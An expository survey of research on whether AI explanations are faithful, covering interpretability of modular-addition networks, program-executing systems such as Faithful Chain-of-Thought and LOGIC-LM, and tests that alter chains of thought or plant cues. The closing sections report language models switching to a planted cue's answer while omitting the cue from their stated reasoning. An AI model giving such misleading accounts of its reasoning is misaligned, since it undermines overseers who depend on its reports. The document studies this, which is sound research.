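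Camburu and colleagues say this should increase trust that the second design gets its labels right "for the right reasons", but the result supports that only in part. "Correct" here means that the reason justifies the label, so it measures plausibility. The second network does depend on the reason, but it may not depend on the argument the reason makes. A network given only human-written reasons could identify the label 96.83% of the time. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the reasons largely follow 28 templates, each typical of one label, so the second network might only need to recognise the template.

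Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model's behaviour instead. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, applied the word-insertion approach to 62 language models from eight families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They made 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets, including e-SNLI. They also simplified the earlier score to the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the label and whether the explanation mentioned it. The new score needs only the model's text, not its probabilities, yet it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original.

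Larger models scored higher. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect. Models trained this way scored higher on common-sense questions but lower on e-SNLI. Much of the difference was due to the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the words that changed the label, but also more of the words that didn't.

This is good evidence that explanations from larger models carry more information about what affected the prediction, but weaker evidence that they carry more information about how it did so. If inserting "former" before "wife" flips the Brady prediction, any explanation containing "former" passes, even if it gives a false account of why the word mattered.

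### Structured explanations without procedures

Wiegreffe and Marasović's highlights correspond to Tan's evidence category, but their other two groups mix procedures with other types. The free-text group, for example, contains BabbleLabble's rules, which are procedures, as well as e-SNLI's reasons. Wiegreffe and Marasović define a structured explanation as one written in natural language under constraints, such as a chain of facts or a fixed set of connecting phrases. This definition covers the text's form but doesn't specify whether a reader could carry out the explanation.

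In WorldTree, a dataset of elementary science questions, each explanation links about six facts through the words they share. Readers can see from the links which facts belong together, but not how to use them to answer the question.

Even a proof can leave out part of the reasoning. Abzianidze discusses a dataset in which systems must prove conclusions from simple facts and rules. In one example, the fact "The cat likes the rabbit" and the rule "If someone likes the bald eagle then they do not like the rabbit" lead to the conclusion that the cat does not like the bald eagle. The proof records which fact and rule were used, but not that the rule has to be applied backwards, since the cat does like the rabbit and so cannot like the eagle. People often find this kind of inference difficult. The proof also cannot show whether the system made the inference or only paired the right fact with the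 right rule.

Abzianidze finds the same fault in EntailmentBank, where trained annotators spent about 20 minutes building each tree of intermediate conclusions. Every step in a tree is itself a small entailment problem with no explanation.

Abzianidze proposes instead to use formal proofs produced by a program called LangPro. To prove that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly", LangPro assumes that both are true and applies rules from a fixed list to break them into simpler statements. This leads to two possible situations. In one, something hovers but does not fly, and in the other, the same things are both many and few. Both are impossible, so the sentences contradict each other. The proof lists the rule and the lines used in each step, so a reader who knows the rules can repeat the step. This is a procedural explanation of how LangPro gets from its logical formulas to the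 label, though LangPro first has to translate the English sentences into those formulas. On a standard test set, LangPro was right 84% of the time, and 94% of the relations it found proofs for were correct.

### Procedures recovered from a network's weights

All the procedures so far came from people or from programs with explicit rules, but researchers have also found procedures inside trained neural networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network that had learned to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 passes the top of the clock and ends at 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

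They found that it adds by rotation. For inputs a and b, the steps are:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes ka/113 of a full turn. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine for a + b, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
3. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer.
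4. Do this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results for each c, and output the c with the highest total.

One frequency would leave too little margin. For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 37. At frequency 35, 45 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals about 1.4.

The quantities in these steps stand for angles, unlike the numbers in a raw list of the network's multiplications, so someone who knows trigonometry could carry out the steps with a calculator. But few people would guess them. The network doesn't use the far more plausible procedure of adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, even though that procedure gives the right answer for every pair.

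Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may encode information it never uses, so finding angles in the network would not be enough to show that the network uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the effect of changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made its performance much worse, while removing the other frequencies did no harm. In one layer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas increased the network's error measure by only 3% and did not change its accuracy.

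The match is close but not perfect. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the error measure fell by 70% when Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the output scores that the algorithm predicts. The written procedure is therefore a slightly cleaner version of what the network computes.

The procedure may also not describe another network trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, and that some architectures use many more frequencies than others. It argues that these networks share a more abstract algorithm, but describing them at that level leaves out some of the steps that distinguish one network from another.

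Recovering a procedure also depends on describing the network in the right terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. When the same weights are analyzed with the equivalent tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and they show that the network converts multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 and 6 can be multiplied by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

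Both of these recent papers still deal only with modular arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that researchers would need to automate the method for larger models, which use more and larger mechanisms to solve much harder tasks. They also knew exactly what the network had to compute for modular addition, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for deciding from a sentence whether two people are married.

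## Why carrying out the explanation makes it faithful

Nanda and colleagues had to work backwards from a network's weights to find the procedure it followed. A designer can avoid this work by fixing the procedure in advance. A person or a model writes out the steps, an *executor* carries them out, and the system outputs the result. The executor can be a person, an ordinary program, a logic solver or a neural network. BabbleLabble produces its votes this way, by running the functions that explain them.

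The argument that such an explanation is faithful has four premises:

1. The steps shown are the steps that the executor carries out.
2. Nothing else influences the prediction.
3. Each step does what its description says.
4. The explanation is of the whole system's prediction, not of how the model that wrote the steps came to write them.

If all four premises hold, the explanation is faithful, because the steps happened as described and nothing else contributed to the prediction. The last premise specifies which process the explanation is about. None of the premises requires the prediction to be correct.

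The conclusion follows easily from the premises, so the difficulty lies in building a system that satisfies them.

### A word problem in two stages

*Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) gives an example of what can happen without an executor. In a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, John has 13 Lego sets and sells them at $15 each to pay for video games. He buys 8 games at $20 each and has $5 left. The task is to find how many sets he still has. In its chain of thought, a language model calculated that 13 sets would sell for $195 and that the games cost $160. It then added the $5 to the $195 to get $200, and answered 0. None of these calculations leads to 0. The model produced the answer as it did the rest of the text, by predicting what comes next, so the answer did not have to follow from the calculations.

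Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a system that Lyu, Havaldar, Stein and others published in 2023, answers a question in two stages. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a program, which is in Python for maths problems. In the problem-solving stage, an ordinary Python interpreter runs the program, and the program's output is the system's answer. The model also writes English comments between the lines of code, where it divides the question into smaller ones, marks which of these depend on others, and identifies the part of the question that supports each line.

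The table shows two programs that a model might write for the Lego problem. Both are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Correct translation | Mistaken translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets at the start | 13 | 13 |
| Money raised | 8 × 20 + 5 = 165 | not calculated |
| Sets sold | 165 ÷ 15 = 11 | 13 |
| Sets left | 13 − 11 = 2 | 13 − 13 = 0 |

The mistaken program treats John as having sold all 13 sets, an easy mistake because the question begins by saying that he plans to sell all his toys. The interpreter returns 0, the same wrong answer as the chain of thought, but this explanation is faithful because the system did get 0 by subtracting 13 from 13. A reader who notices that John needed only $165 can find the faulty line, correct it and run the program again. Correcting the sums in the chain of thought might not have changed its answer.

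Lyu and colleagues tested their system on ten datasets with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The system was more accurate than both direct answers and chains of thought on eight of them. Its average gain over chains of thought was 4.4 percentage points on maths problems, 1.9 on planning, 4.0 on questions that require combining several facts, and 18.1 on working out how people are related.

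These gains show that the design doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but they aren't evidence of faithfulness, which depends only on the design. Lyu claims that the design guarantees faithfulness, but elsewhere in the thesis advises being "extra cautious" about calling similar systems faithful by construction.

### What the reader sees and what the executor runs

The Python interpreter skips the English comments, so the program would still return 0 if the comment beside "sets sold = 13" claimed that John sold only as many sets as he needed to. Lyu intends the guarantee to cover the whole chain, comments included, but justifies it by the fact that the interpreter executes the code. The comments are free-text reasons and can be as unfaithful as any others. This matters most for readers who don't know Python, since the comments may be the only part they can follow.

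Some programs also leave out the steps that lead to the answer. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the two-stage design to logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into facts, rules or constraints, and one of four solvers works out the answer. Suppose one clue in a puzzle about five books on a shelf is that the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The model writes that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that the blue book's number is greater than the yellow book's. The solver then searches for positions that satisfy all the constraints.

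The constraints describe only the puzzle, so a reader can use them to check a proposed order of the books but cannot see how the solver found it. They become part of a procedural explanation only if the solver also outputs its steps, as Abzianidze's LangPro does when it prints a proof. A Python program for a word problem already lists the calculations in order, so it doesn't need to output its steps separately.

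*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system that solves maths problems and records its steps as it works. It matches each problem against 5,741 known types. If the type requires it, a small language model rewrites the problem in a fixed format, and a program written for that type calculates the answer or declines to give one. In one example, the question is how many ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model contributes only the type of problem and the numbers 7 and 3. The program then records that the other four people can sit in 3! = 6 orders around the table, that this leaves four gaps, and that the three can take separate gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. The answer is 6 × 24 = 144.

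Another component turns this record into prose. Bruno argues that this component cannot invent a step, because it has no access to the problem and uses no language model. This is a good reason to think that the prose matches the record, but the record also has to match the calculation. The program returns its answer separately, and Bruno checks that adding a record to a program never changes its answers. The record is therefore a log that a programmer has added beside the calculation, not instructions that the executor follows, so a mistake in the log would not make the answer wrong.

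A similar mistake occurred in another part of the system, which restates results as theorems for Lean, a proof checker. When Bruno first checked all the theorems that accompanied answers on a test set, seven failed. Two of these were false even though the answers were correct, one because it had dropped a coefficient. Bruno repaired all seven.

### Recovering the answer from the steps alone

When a language model writes both the steps and the answer, nobody can inspect an executor to see whether it ran those steps. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. A second system, the "blind" executor, receives the steps but not the question and tries to reach the correct answer. The steps are supposed to leave out the answer and any intermediate results, so that the executor has to do the calculations itself. Within the executor, a language model interprets the steps, and ordinary tools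 do the arithmetic and matching.

Yang's main score is the share of a model's correct answers that the executor also gets right. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both wrote and interpreted the steps, the average score over four ways of prompting was 98.1% on GSM8K but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles.

A high score shows only that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, though Yang takes it as a sign of faithful reasoning. For example, a blind executor following the steps "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more" would reproduce the correct answers of Nanda and colleagues' network, although the network uses rotations. A low score doesn't show that a model ignored its steps. Yang attributes the HotpotQA result to facts missing from the steps, so the score there mainly measures completeness.

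The test also compares the executor's result with the correct answer rather than the model's answer. A model that faithfully carried out the mistaken Lego program would fail, because the program's steps lead to 0 and the correct answer is 2.

Yang's data include some direct evidence that models depart from their steps. GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, gave wrong answers to 65 of 200 problems from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For 16 of those, the executor reached the correct answer from the model's own steps. If the executor only carried out what was written, the steps cannot be a faithful account of the wrong answers. But unlike an ordinary interpreter, the executor relies on a language model to interpret the steps, so it may have repaired faulty ones.

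### Influences that the steps leave out

LOGIC-LM's solvers return nothing when the formulas contain a grammatical error. The system then falls back on a chain of thought, so its answer does not come from executed steps. When GPT-4 translated logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of the translations ran, so about two thirds of the answers came from the fallback. Of the translations that ran, 60.0% gave the correct answer, which amounts to 19.6% of all the questions. The system's accuracy was 43.0%, so more than half of its correct answers also came from the fallback.

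The system can report which route it took or decline to answer. Moxia mostly declines, but a fallback method supplied three of its correct answers on the test set. For those three, it reports that no explanation is available.

A prediction can also depend on steps that run after the executor finishes. For some puzzles, LOGIC-LM uses a language model to turn the solver's output into an answer, and that model could make a mistake. Faithful Chain-of-Thought achieved its best results by writing several programs for each question and choosing the most common answer. Each program then explains only one vote, so a complete explanation would have to include all of them.

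The influence that is hardest to detect occurs before the program is written. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the program. In its toy example, Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob, and Cy not in chair 1. A program can find an arrangement by testing all six possibilities. But the model may already have found in its chain of thought that the order Ann, Bob, Cy works, and write a program that simply prints it. The interpreter carries out the one step shown, but the program omits the reasoning that determined the answer.

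Amonkar and colleagues collected 2,000 outputs from three models on scheduling, logic and block-stacking problems. The instructions told the models to let the program solve the problem. Even so, 85% of the chains of thought contained attempts to solve it, and most of these reached a complete answer. The programs usually worked out the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) instead took over something from the chain of thought:

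- 47 printed an answer that they did not compute.
- 88 computed an answer, but with some of the decisions already fixed.
- 28 searched for an answer in an order chosen so that the one from the chain of thought would come out.

Checking whether the output is correct does not identify programs that print the answer from the chain of thought instead of computing it. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer this way passed. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that computed the answer independently.

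These counts depend on a language model that classified where each program's answer came from. In a blind check on 20 programs, its labels matched a second model's on 19, but it may miss subtler cases. Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. These programs may have repeated a misreading of the problem or copied something that the first model missed.

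Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the solving in their chains of thought by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced names, times and durations with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the text devoted to solving by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. A model that has never seen the values cannot write the final answer into the program. The method works only for problems whose values can be separated from their structure, and the experiment covered only two scheduling datasets.

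### Whether each step matches its description

In Python, a plus sign between two numbers adds them. Readers also rely on the names of quantities, which the interpreter does not check. It will store 13 under the name "sets sold" whether or not John sold 13 sets. Python carries out the subtraction that follows as written, but the name is accurate only if the question was translated correctly into code.

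Larger steps can themselves fail. Bruno reports a fault in the program that Moxia used for probabilities. When the question was how likely a fair die is to show more than 4, the language model translated the condition correctly, but the program had no rule for "greater than" conditions. It therefore counted no matching outcomes and returned 0 instead of 1/3. Describing this step as "count the outcomes greater than 4" would have been false, even though an ordinary program executed it. Bruno changed the program so that it returns no answer when it does not recognise a condition.

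Testers can find faults like this by running a step on cases where they know the result. Neural module networks, whose steps are small neural networks, are harder to verify because a module can learn to do something other than what its name suggests.

### The system's answer and the language model's

*Language Models with Rationality* illustrates why it matters whose prediction the explanation covers. The example question is whether giraffes or spiders give birth to live young. When prompted about each animal separately, the language model outputs "yes" for both, but with higher confidence for spiders, so on its own it would choose "spider". REFLEX, the system built around the model, also prompts it for supporting statements, and the model generates the statements that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal.

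REFLEX then looks for the cheapest way to make these beliefs consistent. Rejecting a statement or a rule costs as much as the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for spiders, 0.8 for giraffes, and 0.9 for each supporting statement and for the rule that connects them to the conclusion. To choose "spider" alone, the solver has to reject the claim about giraffes and also one of the things that support it, at a cost of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. To choose "giraffe", it only has to reject the claim about spiders, at a cost of 0.9. (The confidences are invented, but the model's preference for "spider" and the system's choice of "giraffe" are not.)

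"Giraffes are mammals, and mammals give live birth" is part of a faithful explanation of the system's answer, because the solver's choice depends on it. It cannot explain the language model's own answer, which was different, and *Language Models with Rationality* does not claim it does. A complete explanation of the system's answer would be long, because REFLEX works with more than 350 nodes (statements and rules) per question.

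The solver made the beliefs more consistent without making the answers much more accurate. On one set of science questions, the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied rose from 87.0% to 96.1%, while accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 79.9%. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct. In one, the system concluded that river deltas always provide fresh water because the model had high confidence in two beliefs, that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. An explanation that cites those two beliefs is faithful and shows why the answer was wrong.

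Programs written by a language model have the same limit. The mistaken Lego program explains why the system output 0, but not why the model wrote a program in which John had sold all 13 sets. In another of Lyu's examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The language model supplies the densities of pears and water from memory, and a short logic program compares them. The explanation accurately shows which densities the system compared, but not where the model got them.

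A critic could object that this premise makes faithfulness too easy. If the explanation only has to cover what happens after the model has written the program, then even a program that prints a ready-made answer has a faithful explanation, namely that the system gave the answer because the program told it to print it. The critic is right that a claim of faithfulness means little until its author says where the explanation begins, but that doesn't make every starting point equally useful. The correct Lego program computes its answer from figures in the question as it runs, whereas all of that work is already done before the print-only program runs, so an explanation that starts there misses it. If the whole system includes the language model, as the premise says, then the solving in the model's chain of thought did influence the prediction, and the print-only program leaves it out.

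### Programs that run and programs that mean the right thing

A solver reaches its answer by the steps it takes, even when it works from a mistaken formulation of the problem. Pan and colleagues write that reasoning in LOGIC-LM is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but faithfulness does not require this. The answer's correctness does depend on the formulation, and a program that runs without errors may still misstate the question. The table gives results for LOGIC-LM with GPT-4, before any attempt to repair faulty formulas.

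| Dataset | Translations that ran | Correct answers among those that ran | Chain of thought, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction problems) | 100.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter (deduction in more natural wording) | 99.0% | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 100.0% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
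| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 35.1% |

On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but about one in six gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 did much better when it reasoned in ordinary language. The solver applies its rules exactly, so the errors probably came from the translation. On the other four datasets, LOGIC-LM was more accurate than chains of thought, even with the fallback cases included. Its average accuracy over all five datasets was 74.5%, against 69.6% for chains of thought. With the older GPT-3.5, the averages were 61.1% and 52.0%. The solver helped most when a problem needed many steps of deduction, because a longer deduction does not make the problem much harder to translate.

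Pan and colleagues also let the model revise its formulas in response to the solver's error messages. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. The solver can flag a missing symbol, but it cannot detect that a well-formed formula misstates the problem, as when GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" in one puzzle and put Dan over Eve.

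Newer models still make both kinds of mistake, and the formal language affects which kind is more common. Amonkar and colleagues compared Python with Z3, a solver that takes constraints. Many of the Z3 programs written by one model, Qwen3.8-27B, crashed because they called functions that do not exist, a failure that is at least easy to notice.

The trouble with Python was less visible. On a task that involves planning a series of meetings, the models spent 38% of their chains of thought solving the problem when they had to write Python, compared with about 18% for Z3. Of the 47 programs that printed a ready-made answer, 40 were Python programs that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for this task. In Python, the model has to design the search for a good order of meetings, while in Z3 it can leave the search to the solver. Designers therefore face a trade-off. A Python program shows the reader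 the steps, but the model is more likely to have worked out the answer beforehand. Z3 constraints leave more of the work to the solver, whose steps the reader does not see.

Moxia's results show how much depends on the range of questions. Bruno reports that on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, Moxia answered 95.6% correctly and declined the rest. Bruno designed the problem types with the test problems in view, so, as Bruno acknowledges, these figures measure how much of that collection the types cover, not how the system would do on new problems. Bruno has published the answers and explanations for every problem so that others can check them, but not the program that produced them.

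The system did less well on word problems outside that collection:

| Dataset | Problems | Answered | Wrong | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 277 | 12 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,100 | 171 | 84.5% |
| GSM-HARD | 1,319 | 921 | 291 | 68.4% |

These tests used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model from 2024. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the design does not protect against the rest. In Bruno's words, a problem that the model turns into a plausible but wrong set of equations "is solved faithfully and wrongly".

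The theorems that Lean checks do not help here, because they take the model's version of the problem as given. Lean could verify that 13 − 13 = 0, but someone would still have to reread the question to find out whether John sold all 13 sets.

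## When a neural network carries out the written steps

When a neural network carries out the steps, training determines what each step does. As a result, a list of steps can look complete and end in the right answer even though the network computes that answer in some other way.

### Modules that do each other's work

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program in which each step, called a module, is itself a small neural network. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether trained modules do what their names suggest. One of their datasets, NLVR2, pairs each sentence with two photographs, and the system has to output whether the sentence describes them correctly. For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

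1. *Find* the dogs.
2. *Filter* them, keeping only the black ones.
3. *Count* the dogs, and count the black dogs.
4. Output "true" if the two numbers are equal and "false" if they are not.

Before the program runs, an object detector draws boxes around possible objects in the photographs. *Find* gives each box a probability of containing a dog. *Filter* takes these probabilities and should keep them high only for black dogs. *Count* turns a set of probabilities into a number. If the photographs show one black dog and one dog of another colour, the counts should be 2 for dogs and 1 for black dogs, and the output should be "false".

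Training usually rewards only the final answer. The number of black dogs comes out right if *find* returns every dog and *filter* removes those that aren't black, but also if *find* returns only the black dogs and *filter* does nothing. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, a trained network correctly output "false" even though *find* had missed one of the two dogs because it was already filtering by colour. If *find* returned only the black dog and *count* simply counted, the totals for dogs and black dogs would both be 1 and the output would be "true", so a later module was presumably compensating.

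*Find* can respond to colour because the network represents each word by a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The numbers for "dogs" may therefore contain information about "black". In another example, *find* had to locate llamas but selected none of those in the photograph. The sentence also contained "eating", so the module was probably selecting only llamas that were eating, and none were.

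To measure how common this is, experts drew the boxes that each module should return for 536 examples. An F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above 0.5. The highest possible score is 0.89, because the object detector does not propose a suitable box for every object. Subramanian and colleagues call the property *module-wise faithfulness*. They supplied the correct program for every sentence, so mistakes in the translation step cannot lower the score.

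The most accurate module network in the study got 71.2% of the answers right, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). Its faithfulness score was 0.11, so anyone who took its program as an account of how it reached its answers would have been wrong about most of the intermediate results.

### Keeping a module to its task

In that network, *count* had access to the photographs as well as the probabilities, so it could do the work of *find* and *filter* itself. In one case, *find* returned meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but *count* still output the correct number, three.

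The first remedy was to give *count* only the probabilities. The simplest version adds them up, which forces the earlier modules to produce sensible values. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one dog. Another version, with fewer than 300 learned numbers, allows for overlaps and ignores unlikely boxes.

Subramanian and colleagues also blanked out the rest of the sentence, so that *find* received "dogs" with no information about "black". They trained *find* and *filter* in advance on simpler questions, such as whether there are any red cars, using photographs in which the objects' positions were known.

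| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, *find* only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Count* has access to the photographs | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| *Count* adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| *Count* allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Allows for overlaps, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Allows for overlaps, advance training | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
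| Allows for overlaps, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The best combination raised the score to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. That is a large improvement in the score, but only about half of what was possible.

Some of the remaining gap may come from modules doing their own task badly rather than swapping tasks. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A module that searches for safety pins and fails to recognise them gets the same low score as one that searches for something else. In both cases, a reader who carries out the step will get a different result from the network's, but the step's name misdescribes what the module has learned to do only in the second case.

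The second dataset, DROP, has questions about passages of text, such as reports of American football games. The modules select words and numbers rather than boxes, and the faithfulness score measures how little probability they put on the phrases annotators marked, so a lower score is better. A probability of 0.9 on a marked phrase adds about 0.1 to the score, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

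The network for DROP could use a module that outputs the answer directly, for questions that the other modules cannot express. A program consisting of this module alone explains nothing, and the other modules learn nothing while the network uses it. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer F1 score from 63.5 to 60.8.

Removing modules can also make the remaining ones less faithful. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, the program finds all the touchdowns and then picks the longest. Without a module for picking the longest, *find* has to return only that touchdown, although its name still suggests that it returns them all. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules, the faithfulness score was 8.4, worse than the 6.5 for the full set when some modules were trained directly on what they should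 output. That training had improved the full set's score from 11.2 and slightly raised its F1 score for answers, from 65.3 to 65.7, so greater faithfulness does not always reduce accuracy.

It is unclear whether faithful modules work better on unfamiliar questions. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best on kinds of programs absent from its training data. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Training the modules directly raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3.

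### Changing a chain of thought

Annotators can at least inspect what each module returns, but a language model that writes a chain of thought has no separate modules. The same network writes every step and then the answer, and it may compute the answer directly from the question without using the steps.

One way to test whether a neural network carries out the written steps is to change them and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and others introduced several such tests in 2023, such as removing steps or making the model answer before it has finished writing them. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they found signs of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models.

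Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, applied the idea to very small networks they had trained themselves. The task is arithmetic modulo 97 with one written step. For "2 × 9 − 19", a correct chain continues "18 − 19" and then "96", because −1 counts as 96. A network can get the 96 from the written step or from the original question, which Wang and colleagues call *stepwise* and *skip-step* reasoning. Both produce the same text unless someone changes the written step. If an experimenter replaces the 18 with 50, a stepwise network should output 31, while a skip-step network should still output 96.

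Whether a network learned stepwise or skip-step reasoning depended on how many of the written steps in its training data contained errors. When few did, the networks became stepwise, even though both methods fit error-free training data perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since computing the answer takes one operation from the step "18 − 19" and two from the original question. Making the question longer strengthened the effect. Once the share of faulty steps passed a threshold, the networks switched to skip-step reasoning. The training answers were still correct, so the question now predicted the answer better than the step did.

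Ordinary training on step-by-step text can produce a network that uses its written steps or one that skips them, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone. These networks are small and write only a single step, so they cannot show how often large models skip their steps. Sun lists several recent attempts to train language models so that their answers depend more on what they have written.

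Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They interrupted the chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer at once. This gave a series of provisional answers, starting with one from before the model wrote any reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, the provisional answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

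That average covers very different tasks. The table gives the share of cases where the answer never changed, ignoring changes that lasted only a few sentences.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Maths problems, mostly with numerical answers | 23.5% | 14.6% |

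When GPT-OSS-20B chose a tool, nearly all of its written reasoning came after a choice it would have made anyway. On maths problems, the answer usually depended on at least some of its written reasoning. These results fit earlier work. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two groups of researchers found in 2025 that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer.

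"Decide early" still overstates these results. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability. An option could lead with 30% at the start and rise to 95% as the model worked through the question, and this would count as no change. Text written after the last change may also be a check that could have overturned the answer but didn't.

The other experiment by Datta and colleagues gives firmer evidence that much of the text is unnecessary. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether its provisional answer was already final, and stopped the reasoning when the classifier's confidence was high enough. With Qwen3-4B, this shortened the reasoning by about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On three harder sets of questions, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning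 still came after the last change of answer. Datta and colleagues did not test much larger models.

A model may also correct an altered step and so give the same answer. For example, if an experimenter changes "13 × 15 = 195" to "13 × 15 = 200", the model may still use 195. The test then counts the step as unused, even though the model might have relied on the original version.

A finer test measures how much each step depends on earlier ones. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence at a time from a finished chain and calculate how much less probable each later sentence becomes. They then fit a linear model that gives every earlier sentence a weight for every later one. If a sentence refers to the total from two lines before, removing that total should make the sentence less probable. On chains from four models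 and five datasets, these weights predicted the effect of removing sentences better than two alternative methods. The weights could reveal that a step does not depend on the results it cites, but they cannot show what the network does with the results it uses.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) states the general limit as a theorem. If two mechanisms respond identically to every change a tester makes, no test based on those responses can tell them apart, even if one is faithful and the other is not. The paper also reports that when programs classified chains as faithful or unfaithful, over 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random variation between runs rather than from changes in the wording or the task.

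### Planting a cue in the question

The other main test changes the question rather than the chain of thought. An experimenter adds a cue that favours a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the cue influenced it and should appear in the chain of thought. In 2023 Turpin and others found that models often switched to the suggested answer and justified it without mentioning the cue.

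Models trained to write long chains of thought have the same problem. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and others reported in 2025 that when these models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) also planted hints, in over 9,000 test cases, and found that models systematically underreported them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, begins by reproducing these results with three kinds of cue: the professor's opinion, a label hidden in the formatting of the question, and black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. With three small models and three sets of questions, at least 80% of the chains that ended in a switch to the suggested answer did not mention the cue. Nearly all of them left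 it out when it was the hidden label or the black squares. The rates were also high with two larger models, though they fell as low as 65% on one set of questions.

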